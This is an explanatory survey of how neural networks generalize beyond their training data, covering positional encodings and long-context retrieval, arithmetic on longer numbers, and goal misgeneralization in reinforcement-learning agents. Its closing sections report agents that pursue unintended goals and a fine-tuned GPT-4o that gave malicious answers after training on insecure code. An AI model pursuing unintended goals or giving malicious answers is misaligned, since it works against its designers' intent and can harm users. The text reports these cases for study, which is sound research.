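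Singh and colleagues prove that a RoPE head that has learned to attend a certain number of places back will keep doing so at any length, provided that no new distance gets a higher attention score. This helps explain why RoPE can do well at unseen lengths in small experiments. In their copying task, where the correct token was at most three places back, accuracy was at least 83% at three times the training length. Language models also have to use information from thousands of tokens back, and their attention scores at new distances may not meet this condition.

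#### Extending a RoPE model

Position interpolation divides every position by the same factor. To process 16,384 tokens with a model trained on 8,192, it halves all the positions, so the slowest pair again turns by 0.95 radians over the whole input. But the fastest pair now turns by half a radian between neighboring tokens instead of one, which makes nearby positions harder to distinguish. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) cites evidence that interpolation helps when the relevant distance grows with the input but impairs retrieval at a fixed distance.

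YaRN treats each pair according to its speed. With a common setting, it leaves pairs that complete at least 32 turns in the training window unchanged, fully interpolates those that complete less than one, and partly interpolates the rest. In the example with 64 pairs, about 26 stay unchanged and 14 are fully interpolated. YaRN also slightly increases the differences between scores. HoPE instead stops the slow pairs from rotating, so they compare the content of two tokens regardless of distance. If it rotates only the pairs that complete a turn within 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 stop rotating. Developers can add YaRN to a finished model, whereas the HoPE models discussed below used HoPE from the start of training.

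A third approach keeps exact positions for nearby tokens and assigns a shared position to each group of distant tokens. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the smallest group size that keeps all distant positions within the training range. It extended Qwen3 models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens without further training, using groups of four at the longest length. Averaged over lengths from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, rose from 73% to 87%. YaRN raised that score to 78% but lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 61% to 53%.

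### Attention dilution

Even if every position is familiar, a longer input contains more tokens that compete for attention. Suppose one token's score exceeds those of n − 1 equal rivals by Δ. After exponentiation, it counts e^Δ times as much as each rival, so its weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)).

For Δ = 8, the weight is about 0.75 when n = 1,000 and 0.03 when n = 100,000. At the longer length, the token still has the highest score, but the other tokens together receive 97% of the attention. Singh and colleagues derive a similar formula for RoPE, in which the other tokens' scores can differ, and their measurements matched it fairly well.

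Logarithmic scaling counteracts dilution by increasing the differences between attention scores as the input grows. If one token's score leads those of the other n − 1 tokens by Δ, multiplying all scores by s · ln n increases the lead to sΔ · ln n when s · ln n is greater than 1. The token's attention weight becomes 1 / (1 + (n − 1)n^(−sΔ)). As n grows, this weight approaches 1 if sΔ is greater than 1, and 0 if it is smaller. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses this method to search through a million tokens, with s initially set to 0.43. At that value, a token's weight approaches 1 if its original lead is greater than about 2.3.

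In practice, competing tokens don't all have the same attention score. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right amount of scaling depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest. That dependence explains why earlier analyses recommended factors ranging from the square root of log n to (log n)². Too little scaling leaves the leading tokens tied, and too much concentrates attention on very few tokens. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that no single factor suits every attention head. Even so, in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a rough correction that grew logarithmically with position extended retrieval further than a fixed factor of 1.5.

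Sparse attention instead limits how many tokens compete for weight. Researchers often measure how widely attention spreads by its entropy, which is ln m if the weight is divided equally among m tokens. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that if only the k highest-scoring tokens receive any weight, the entropy can't exceed ln k, however long the input is. But the model still has to choose the right k tokens from more candidates as the input gets longer.

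### One training window, seven models

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) separates these causes by comparing language models with 345 million parameters and a training window of 8,192 tokens (8K). The training set contained about 30 billion tokens, and 5% of the samples were retrieval tasks like those in the tests.

One architecture used full attention, in which each token can attend to all earlier ones. The other three used sparse attention. HiLS divides the text into chunks and lets each token attend to the 32 chunks it ranks highest, plus the most recent 512 tokens. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) also selects a fixed number of blocks, while DashAttention can select more as the input grows. The paper and HiLS share several authors.

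The tests came from RULER. The model had to find one planted fact, find the right one among several similar facts, or follow a chain of variables such as A = 5, B = A, C = B. For each task, the table gives the percentage of correct answers at 8K, 16K, 32K, 128K and 512K, in that order:

| Architecture and encoding | One fact | Several similar facts | Variable chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 / 99 | 91 / 85 / 89 / 88 / 91 | 73 / 65 / 67 / 69 / 52 |
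| HiLS, T5 | 100 / 100 / 99 / 97 / 96 | 95 / 90 / 88 / 64 / 66 | 81 / 73 / 59 / 35 / 27 |
| HiLS, no encoding | 99 / 92 / 44 / 3 / 0 | 91 / 66 / 16 / 0 / 0 | 77 / 43 / 6 / 0 / 0 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Full attention, HoPE | 100 / 99 / 75 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 92 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 54 / 16 / 5 / 0 / 0 |
| NSA, HoPE | 89 / 61 / 25 / 9 / 0 | 58 / 24 / 10 / 2 / 0 | 33 / 3 / 5 / 0 / 0 |
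| DashAttention, HoPE | 85 / 71 / 13 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 18 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 13 / 7 / 0 / 0 |

When only the encoding varied, HiLS models ranged from complete failure at twice the training length to 99% accuracy at 64 times that length. Changing the architecture while keeping the HoPE encoding also had a very large effect.

Unfamiliar rotations explain much of RoPE's failure. When Hu and colleagues applied YaRN to a full-attention RoPE model without retraining it, single-fact accuracy rose from 0% to 99% at 16K and was still 44% at 128K. YaRN also sharpens attention, so this test alone doesn't prove that the unfamiliar rotations caused the failure. But the sharpening factor at 16K is only about 1.07, and the full-attention HoPE model scored 99% at that length without sharpening. YaRN helped much less with the variable chains, where accuracy reached 21% at 16K and 1% at 128K.

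Dilution explains much of what went wrong with full attention and HoPE. Average attention entropy rose from 4.44 at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, roughly equivalent to going from attention spread evenly over 85 tokens to attention spread evenly over 1,200. Hu and colleagues then scaled the queries logarithmically, which increased the differences between attention scores by at most 14% at 32K. Accuracy with several similar facts rose from 4% to 97% at that length, and single-fact accuracy rose from 1% to 100% at 64K.

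#### Positional overfitting without an encoding

A transformer with causal attention can learn about positions without a positional encoding (NoPE). For example, if a head attends evenly to all the tokens so far, the first token gets a weight of 1/n at position n, which later layers can use to estimate the position.

In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared encodings on reasoning and mathematical tasks and found that models with no positional encoding (NoPE) generalized well to longer inputs. Tang and colleagues note that developers have since adopted NoPE in parts of some released models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2. In the 2026 comparison, however, the NoPE model found a single fact only 44% of the time at 32K tokens and almost never at 128K.

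Hu and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict a token's position from the model's internal numbers. For HiLS with NoPE, the probes' error was 40% lower than that of a constant guess after 10,000 training steps and 47% lower after 30,000. With HoPE, the reduction stayed between 14% and 15%. Over the same period, the NoPE model's average test score rose from 82% to 89% at 8K tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128K.

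This pattern suggests positional overfitting, in which a model comes to rely on position patterns that hold only within the training window. Probes fitted within 8K also became inaccurate between 16K and 32K, roughly where retrieval failed. The evidence is correlational, and Hu and colleagues probed only three HiLS models. The drop from 42% to 1% also means that the result of comparing encodings can depend on when training stops, which may partly explain why NoPE looked better in 2023.

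#### Stable attention to the wrong text

With HoPE, NSA's entropy changed by only 0.31 on average between 8K and 64K, compared with 2.64 for full attention and 0.20 for HiLS. But NSA's accuracy at finding a single planted fact fell from 89% at 8K to 25% at 32K and 9% at 128K, which suggests that dilution was not the only remaining problem.

Hu and colleagues checked how the sparse models ranked the blocks of text. At 8K, at least one layer of NSA ranked the block containing the single planted fact first in 29% of cases and among the top eight in 84%. At 64K, those figures fell to 10% and 34%. NSA's attention stayed concentrated, but often on blocks without the answer. HiLS with HoPE ranked the right block first in 97% of cases at 8K and 98% at 64K.

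The encoding affected this ranking too. At 64K, with several similar facts present, HiLS with NoPE placed the necessary text among its top eight chunks 96% of the time but ranked it first only 28%. So the model usually had access to the answer but ranked another chunk above it.

### Regularization

Positional overfitting depends on training as well as on the encoding. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter transformers on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and tested them at two to four times that length. With weight decay, performance on the longer texts was best between 12,000 and 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, with a RULER score 55% higher, but fell to almost half that peak by the end of training.

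In the earlier two-weight model, weight decay improved an out-of-support prediction by removing the influence of a random starting weight. Here, it made predictions at unseen lengths worse. Both results make sense if weight decay changes which solution training selects, regardless of whether that solution is correct outside the training data.

Dropout helped if the researchers applied it after normalization. Dropout sets some of a network's internal numbers to zero and usually multiplies the rest by a constant to keep their average unchanged. In most transformers, a normalization step comes next and divides the numbers by their overall size, which dropout has increased. As a result, the average signal that reaches the next layer is weaker in training than in use.

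Vasylenko and colleagues tested dropout before and after normalization on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters that uses RoPE in some layers and NoPE in the others. They limited attention in the RoPE layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens, the length used in training, so those layers never had to handle a new distance. The model still failed every needle test at 8K, so unfamiliar rotations can't have been the whole problem. They then trained several versions on another billion tokens at the same length. The versions without dropout also failed. Dropout before normalization gave 82% accuracy at 8K and 6% at 16K, while dropout after normalization gave 100% at every length up to 256K.

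The improvement came with a drop in the overall RULER score at lengths seen in training, from 83.5 to 74.1. Dropout seems to address a problem other than dilution, because adding length-dependent attention scaling improved the results further. In one test of learning from many examples in the prompt, the scaling raised the score at 512K from 68 to 76.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues had found that dropout severely impaired extrapolation in their addition experiments. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to its placement.

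### Low perplexity, retrieval and computation

Many papers measure performance on long inputs by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Perplexity can stay low on long texts even if a model ignores most of the text, because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. A model that used only the last 1,000 tokens could continue a novel fluently but be unable to answer questions about what happened in the first chapter.

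Perplexity and RULER scores can rank extension methods differently. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Dual Chunk Attention had a lower (better) perplexity than Dynamic NTK, 8.77 against 9.13, but also a lower (worse) RULER score, 81.1% against 83.5%.

Huo and Li compared ordinary RoPE with a version whose rotations repeat every 256 tokens, in small models that combined short-range attention with a few NoPE layers. They trained the models on 768-token texts, then for a while on texts twice as long. At about 16,000 tokens, ordinary RoPE with YaRN and the repeating version had almost the same perplexity on text like the training data (7.1 and 7.15), but the repeating version was better at recognizing a passkey from earlier in the text.

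Schröder and colleagues attribute RoPE's weakness to unfamiliar angles at high positions. But the RoPE layers could attend only to the last 256 tokens, and in exact arithmetic RoPE scores depend only on the distance between tokens, so longer inputs would not have exposed those layers to new relative positions. Rounding may partly explain the weakness. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a common 16-bit number format distorts the distances that RoPE encodes.

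Finding a fact is also easier than working with it. SmolLM3 with dropout found the needle every time at 32K but scored only 25.5 across all the RULER tasks. The full-attention HoPE model with logarithmic scaling found the single fact in every test at 64K but followed the variable chains correctly only 21% of the time, compared with 54% at 8K without scaling.

Deciding which of two symbols is more common doesn't require retrieval, only the even attention described earlier, so dilution isn't an obstacle. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers trained on inputs of up to 32 symbols could learn to do this, and to look up a single item, at lengths up to 256. But when the task involved brackets with a limited nesting depth, the models learned it at the training lengths and failed on longer inputs, although a C-RASP program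 for the task exists.

A familiar length doesn't guarantee correct computation either. When five pretrained language models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, none could reliably identify the more common of two symbols in a sequence of 128, a very short input for these models. For the small transformers, Altabaa and colleagues tried nine positional encodings and found that different tasks required different ones. Current theories of what transformers can compute don't explain this.

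## What happens in arithmetic with numbers beyond the training range?

A sum can differ from a network's training data in three ways. Its numbers can be larger than any in training but have no more digits, as in Kripke's example, where the known sums use numbers up to 56 and the question is 68 + 57. Its numbers can also have more digits than any in training. Finally, its numbers can have a familiar size and length, but adding them can require a pattern of carries that never appeared in training.

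Long chains of carries are easy to overlook because random data contain so few of them. A column in a random sum produces its own carry when its digits add up to ten or more, which happens 45% of the time. It passes on a carry from the right only if its digits add up to exactly nine, which happens 10% of the time. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next nine is about 0.45 × 0.1⁹, so 20 million random sums of 20-digit numbers would probably not contain a single such chain. Such sums are inside the support unless researchers deliberately exclude them, but the training set may not contain any.

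### A shortcut that works on short numbers

To add 2,746 and 1,258, we start with the units column, where 6 + 8 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, the hundreds give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, and the thousands give 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 4,004. A procedure that works at any length has to match up the digits in each column, add them to the carry from the right, pass on any new carry, and stop after the last column. In this example, the thousands digit depends on the units digits because a carry passes through every column between them.

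Suppose a network works out the carry into each column from only the two columns to its right, and assumes that nothing was carried into those. This is always correct for two-digit numbers, which have no other columns. In 2,746 + 1,258, the tens and the hundreds each add up to nine, so a carry from the units passes through both into the thousands. The network misses it and answers 3,004 instead of 4,004. The shortcut would get about 64% of random 100-digit sums completely right, because in those sums no carry passes through two consecutive columns that each add up to nine.

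Random test sets are poor at exposing such shortcuts. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) held out a random fifth of all two-digit sums and found that a simple baseline that could only reuse column steps from the other four fifths got every held-out sum right. When Shintani instead held out the sums with sustained carries, the baseline got none right, because the remaining data lacked the steps it needed.

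### Gaps inside the range and numbers beyond it

*Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) trained small transformers to add and subtract single digits, leaving out every expression that combined 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, solved all the missing expressions at its best points in training. Models with 5,000 to 10 million parameters solved all the other expressions but none of the missing ones. On numbers up to 19, though, the smallest model scored 0% on the new additions and 4.75% on the new subtractions. Single-digit problems contain no examples of adding one tens digit to another, so the training data provided little information about how to do it.

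Earlier experiments found a similar limit with much longer numbers. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained versions of Google's T5 on numbers with up to 15 digits. Models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters all scored zero at 20 digits. After training on up to 50 digits, the largest model got 98.8% of additions right on numbers of up to 60 digits. More examples of the same lengths didn't help. A model trained on up to 30 digits and tested on 60 scored between 20% and 50% whether it had 100,000 examples or 10 million.

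Nogueira and colleagues labeled each digit with its place, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", and the labels revealed a pattern in the model's mistakes. In one 60-digit sum, the model wrote the first 23 labels in the right order, skipped from 10e38 to 10e27, and then continued correctly to 10e0. The skip made the answer ten digits too short.

In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on three-digit addition and found that they had zero accuracy on longer numbers, but that their errors were completely predictable. For all pairs of numbers below 10,000, the output was the sum of the two numbers without their thousands digits. For example, 1,349 + 2,705 gave 1,054, which is 349 + 705. Multiplication followed the same rule, so 3,128 × 4,256 gave 32,768, which is 128 × 256.

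The format of the data helps explain this rule. The researchers padded all the numbers with zeros, so the models saw a thousands digit in training, but it was always 0. This made it a frozen input, like those in the minimum-degree experiments. Padding also gives three-digit and four-digit numbers the same length, so a change in the number of digits only changes the values at familiar positions.

### Four obstacles between two digits and three

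Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 possible column steps, but the networks still failed on three-digit numbers. Each time Shintani changed the training data to correct one kind of error, another became visible.

Changing only the layout, by writing the same sums with extra leading zeros, as in 049+007=0056, reduced accuracy from 92% to 0.08%. None of the four alternative ways of handling position that Shintani tried fixed this. Including the wider layout in training raised accuracy on it to 44%.

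With true three-digit numbers, the next problem was the hundreds digit of the answer. The largest training sum is 99 + 99 = 198, so this digit had always been 0 or 1 and had only shown whether the tens column produced a carry. The networks kept treating it as a carry marker and got almost no three-digit sums right. Examples aimed at this mistake raised accuracy to only 2.5% to 4.5%. The top two digits were now right in 31% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of sum, but the networks often got the lower digits wrong.

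The most effective remedy was to train on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones, which brought accuracy to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for the same amount of unrelated training. In a slightly larger network, 95% to 97% of the answers that were still wrong despite correct upper digits had an error only in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did.

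These networks have only one or two layers, and the later scores don't measure extrapolation from two digits because they come after changes to the training data. But the experiment shows that a network can be trained on all the column steps and still not combine them into a procedure for longer numbers.

### Learning the digits in the wrong order

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Shattered Compositionality* that one reason networks don't learn the addition procedure taught in school is that training first picks up the correlations that are easiest to find. They trained transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. People start with the units because carries move from right to left, but the networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first.

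Individual digits of the four numbers give very different amounts of information about the total. If one number starts with a 9, the total is likely to be larger, so its thousands digit is partly predictable. But knowing that one number ends in a 9 doesn't help predict the total's last digit, which is equally likely to be any digit until we know the last digits of the other three. The networks seemed to need to learn the upper digits before they could learn the lower ones. When the researchers replaced the thousands digits of the training answers with random ones, the networks never learned the digits below them.

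Partly learned skills can interfere with each other on unusual inputs. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained a network to sort four numbers, and its error rate on ordinary lists was 1.7%. They also tested lists containing pairs such as 6,589 and 6,682, where the smaller number has the smaller hundreds digit but the larger units digit. The network mixed up the digits of different numbers in 6.6% of these lists, for instance by swapping final digits to produce 6,582 and 6,689. It did this in 3.6% of lists where the smaller number had the smaller digit in both places. The numbers in these lists had no more digits than those in training and were no larger.

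Transformers can fail at multiplication even on the kind of numbers used in training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on products of four-digit numbers, and it got fewer than 1% right. A 12-layer model did no better. The small model learned the lowest three digits and the highest one, but never the four in between. Middle digits depend on many single-digit products. The thousands digit, for example, depends on four products in its own column and on carries from six products in lower columns.

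The same two-layer architecture reached 100% when the training examples at first included written intermediate steps, which the researchers then gradually removed. Bai and colleagues found that the first layer of this model combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieved the ones it needed. The model also learned the task without written steps when it was given an extra training objective of predicting the running sum. The architecture could therefore represent the calculation, but ordinary training got stuck before finding it.

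### Helping the network line up the digits

If the main difficulty is aligning the columns, a better way of writing or encoding the numbers should help. In an early test, *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) extended addition from 10 digits to 12 by changing the format or the positional encoding, while ordinary training gave no extrapolation.

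Many researchers reverse the digits, so that each digit of the answer depends only on one pair of digits and one carry. In the usual order, a model has to work out all the carries before it can write the first digit. But reversal doesn't always help with longer numbers. Nogueira and colleagues trained a model with 220 million parameters on numbers of up to 50 digits. On numbers of up to 60 digits, it scored 86% in the usual order and 0% in reverse. They suspect that the usual order helped because the model had to set the length of the answer when it wrote the first place label.

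In the addition experiment by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, index hints are matching letters that mark which digits belong together. They also double the length of the answer, and results with them varied greatly between random seeds.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses the positional encoding to mark each digit's place in its number. Its Abacus embeddings restart the position count at the beginning of every number. When the digits are reversed, all the units share one learned vector, all the tens share another, and so on. A position that never occurs in training would have an untrained vector, so during training the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100. Numbers with 20 digits can then use positions up to 119, so training covers nearly all the vectors that a 120-digit number needs.

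Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits had an average accuracy of 92.9% on longer sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits. Using each layer more than once and feeding the input in again along the way raised average accuracy to 99.1%. Both averages are over three runs. Some models could still add 120-digit numbers, which is about where the trained vectors run out. McLeish and colleagues note that a wider range of random starting values would extend this limit.

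This method helped with longer numbers but not with longer lists when McLeish and colleagues also trained models to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. With numbers of up to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings gave 69% accuracy, compared with 55% for FIRE, the encoding used in the earlier addition experiment. With lists of up to 30 numbers, Abacus embeddings gave 10% and FIRE 21%.

#### Encoding the value of a number

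Barman and colleagues tested similar aids on pretrained language models. One of them gives the model an extra vector for each whole number, made from waves with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The position within a cycle of 10 gives the last digit, and the position within a cycle of 100 gives the last two. After fine-tuning on 50,000 additions, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Longest training numbers | Aid | Familiar lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
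|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | None | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Number encoding | 99.5% | 58% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | None | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number encoding | 98% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | None | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number encoding | 98.5% | 73% | 10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus-style positions | 92% | 73% | 34% |
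| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | None | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number encoding | 99% | 34% | 8% |

The aids extended the range by a digit or two, beyond which accuracy collapsed. By default, the longest wave in the number encoding has a period of 10¹², so the encoding conveys the leading digits of longer numbers only as a rough magnitude. Barman and colleagues also tested whether a simple probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama's internal state for small numbers. The probe succeeded 13% of the time without the encoding and 85% with it. Despite this improvement, the model still couldn't add much longer numbers.

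The Abacus-style result is weaker than that of McLeish and colleagues, who also trained on up to 20 digits, but the training differed in other ways. McLeish and colleagues trained new models on 20 million sums, while Barman and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on far fewer. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey with new experiments, finds that changes to a model's architecture or to how it splits numbers into tokens often can't be carried over to already pretrained models.

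### Learning about length from a related task

A model can also learn to handle longer inputs from a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on short examples of one task together with examples of a related task that were up to twice as long:

| Main task | Longest examples | Related task | Longest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 digits | Addition without carries, and marking the carries | 32 digits |
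| Addition | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
| Addition | 8 digits | Multiplication with written steps | 16 digits |
| Copying text | 16 characters | Finding what followed a given piece of text | 32 characters |
| Reversing text and switching its case | 16 characters | Reversing text, and switching its case, separately | 32 characters |
| Recording a search through a maze | 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path | 64 nodes |

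Models trained only on short additions failed beyond 16 digits. When also trained on one of the related tasks, some could add numbers with up to about 32 digits, although they had never seen an addition that long. In the version with separate carries, accuracy was low again beyond 32 digits, where neither task had any training examples.

Seeing longer inputs is not enough by itself, since addition did not improve when the second task was to copy the first of two long numbers. The two parts of addition, digit sums without carries and the carries themselves, helped more together than either did alone, and the digit sums helped more than the carries. Among the arithmetic pairs that transferred, those with better transfer had more similar attention patterns across the two tasks, which suggests that the tasks shared part of a mechanism.

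The effect was not reliable. Each pairing had five runs with the same data but different starting weights, and some runs failed to transfer. Accuracy between 17 and 32 digits also fluctuated widely during training. In tests with training lengths from 4 to 256 digits, transfer worked best when neither task's examples were more than twice as long as the other's.

Pretraining on ordinary text and code seems to have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on short additions and mazes. Later checkpoints did better on longer additions and mazes, although the model could hardly do such additions before fine-tuning. Looking for examples of the same task is therefore not enough to judge whether a length is new to a language model. A model that has never seen a 30-digit addition may have learned to line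 up long strings from other data.

### Arithmetic in current language models

Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, which were then among the strongest models available. The main benchmark, Number Cookbook, has 44 combinations of tasks and number formats, including arithmetic, comparing decimals, converting fractions and picking out digits. Ni ran Gemini both with minimal thinking and with high thinking, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The percentages of exactly correct answers were:

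| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 |

Written reasoning almost eliminated the drop in accuracy on longer numbers but used about 6,000 extra tokens per question. It helped most with tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic and extracting digits, where accuracy on longer numbers rose by 29 percentage points. On tasks such as comparing numbers and converting between formats, it rose by 9 points. On shorter numbers, high thinking slightly lowered the overall score.

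We can't tell from these scores how well the models extrapolate. The scores combine many tasks, and "longer" means longer than a limit the benchmark set, because the companies don't publish their training data. There are about 8 × 10⁹⁹ pairs of 50-digit numbers, so a model has almost certainly never seen a particular random pair. If it adds them correctly, it must have computed the answer, but it may have been trained on thousands of other sums of the same length. A wrong answer doesn't establish that the length was outside the training range either, since models also make mistakes at lengths they were trained on.

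Written steps don't necessarily show how a model reached its answer. Barman and colleagues gave several open models an explicit rule for adding numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every intermediate state. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. If each digit carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy at 35 digits would be about 48% for Qwen and 25% for Llama. Qwen's decline could therefore be mostly an accumulation of small errors, but Llama's is much steeper than this predicts. Even at five digits, only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of states, so it got the other 66 right without following the rule correctly.

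Models can make more mistakes when they have more numbers to add, even if each number is short. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues took 50 school-level word problems and added up to six clauses to each, such as one about more customers who each buy some DVDs. All ten open models they tested became less accurate as the problems grew, often because they left out a number or counted it twice.

Ni did not test the models with code. Languages such as Python add whole numbers of any practical length exactly, so a model that can run code only has to choose the right operation and copy the digits correctly. Copying can fail at unfamiliar lengths, and McLeish and colleagues noted in 2024 that models with code interpreters still made errors on algorithmic tasks. Code is the obvious choice for a user who needs the right sum, but a correct answer obtained this way gives little information about how the network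 itself would add numbers beyond its training range.

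## Do learned goals and values carry over to situations training never covered?

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, with rewards instead of correct answers. The agent takes actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, the agent gets the same reward whichever one it learns, so the reward doesn't make it more likely to learn the one the designers intended.

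*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. The layout changed from level to level, but in training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. Running to the right therefore earned the same 10 points as heading for the coin.

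The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, which the training levels could never have produced. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with all ten random seeds. The trained agents still reached the coin more often than the researchers calculated an agent that couldn't see it would by accident, so the coin's position had some influence on them.

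Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, because an agent that runs past a coin in those levels loses reward. A similar remedy worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find cheese that was originally always in the upper right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around that corner, the agent still relied on the location, and it stopped only once the region was quite large. One likely reason is that going to the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so it lost little reward by doing so.

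### A wrong goal or a missing skill?

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but it would have lost a skill, so the term would not apply. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's recorded actions, the first that it is maximizing some reward and the second that it is following an arbitrary set of rules. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its actions more probable than the second does. "Goal" therefore describes the agent's behavior, and the definition implies nothing about what the agent experiences or represents internally.

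Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with intact skills and the wrong goal can reach much worse outcomes than an incompetent one. The addition models that dropped a carry produced wrong sums, but they did not use any remaining ability to pursue another goal.

We also can't call a goal wrong without knowing what the designers intended. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could go to a red line or a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data fit both goals, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things.

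An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the intended goal. In one game, keys open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

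*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that the DeepMind researchers had not designed. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert agent visited them in the right order, and following it earned reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new guide and received one penalty after another. It could observe the penalties, but they didn't change its weights because training had ended.

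Shah and colleagues found a milder example in Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, where it had to ask the user for both values before calculating. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when an expression contained only numbers, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?"

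### Which training data?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, often followed by reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own support. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model only on programming tasks and then asks it for quick ways to make money. This question is outside the support of the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data very probably contained many like it, with answers that included financial advice, scams and jokes. "Outside the support" is therefore ambiguous unless we name the training stage.

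Only their rewards and the biases of their architecture and training shaped what the game agents learned. A fine-tuned language model starts from weights that already encode many ways of answering the question about money, and fine-tuning can make one of them more likely even if the fine-tuning data doesn't include the question.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on matched control data did not show the effect.

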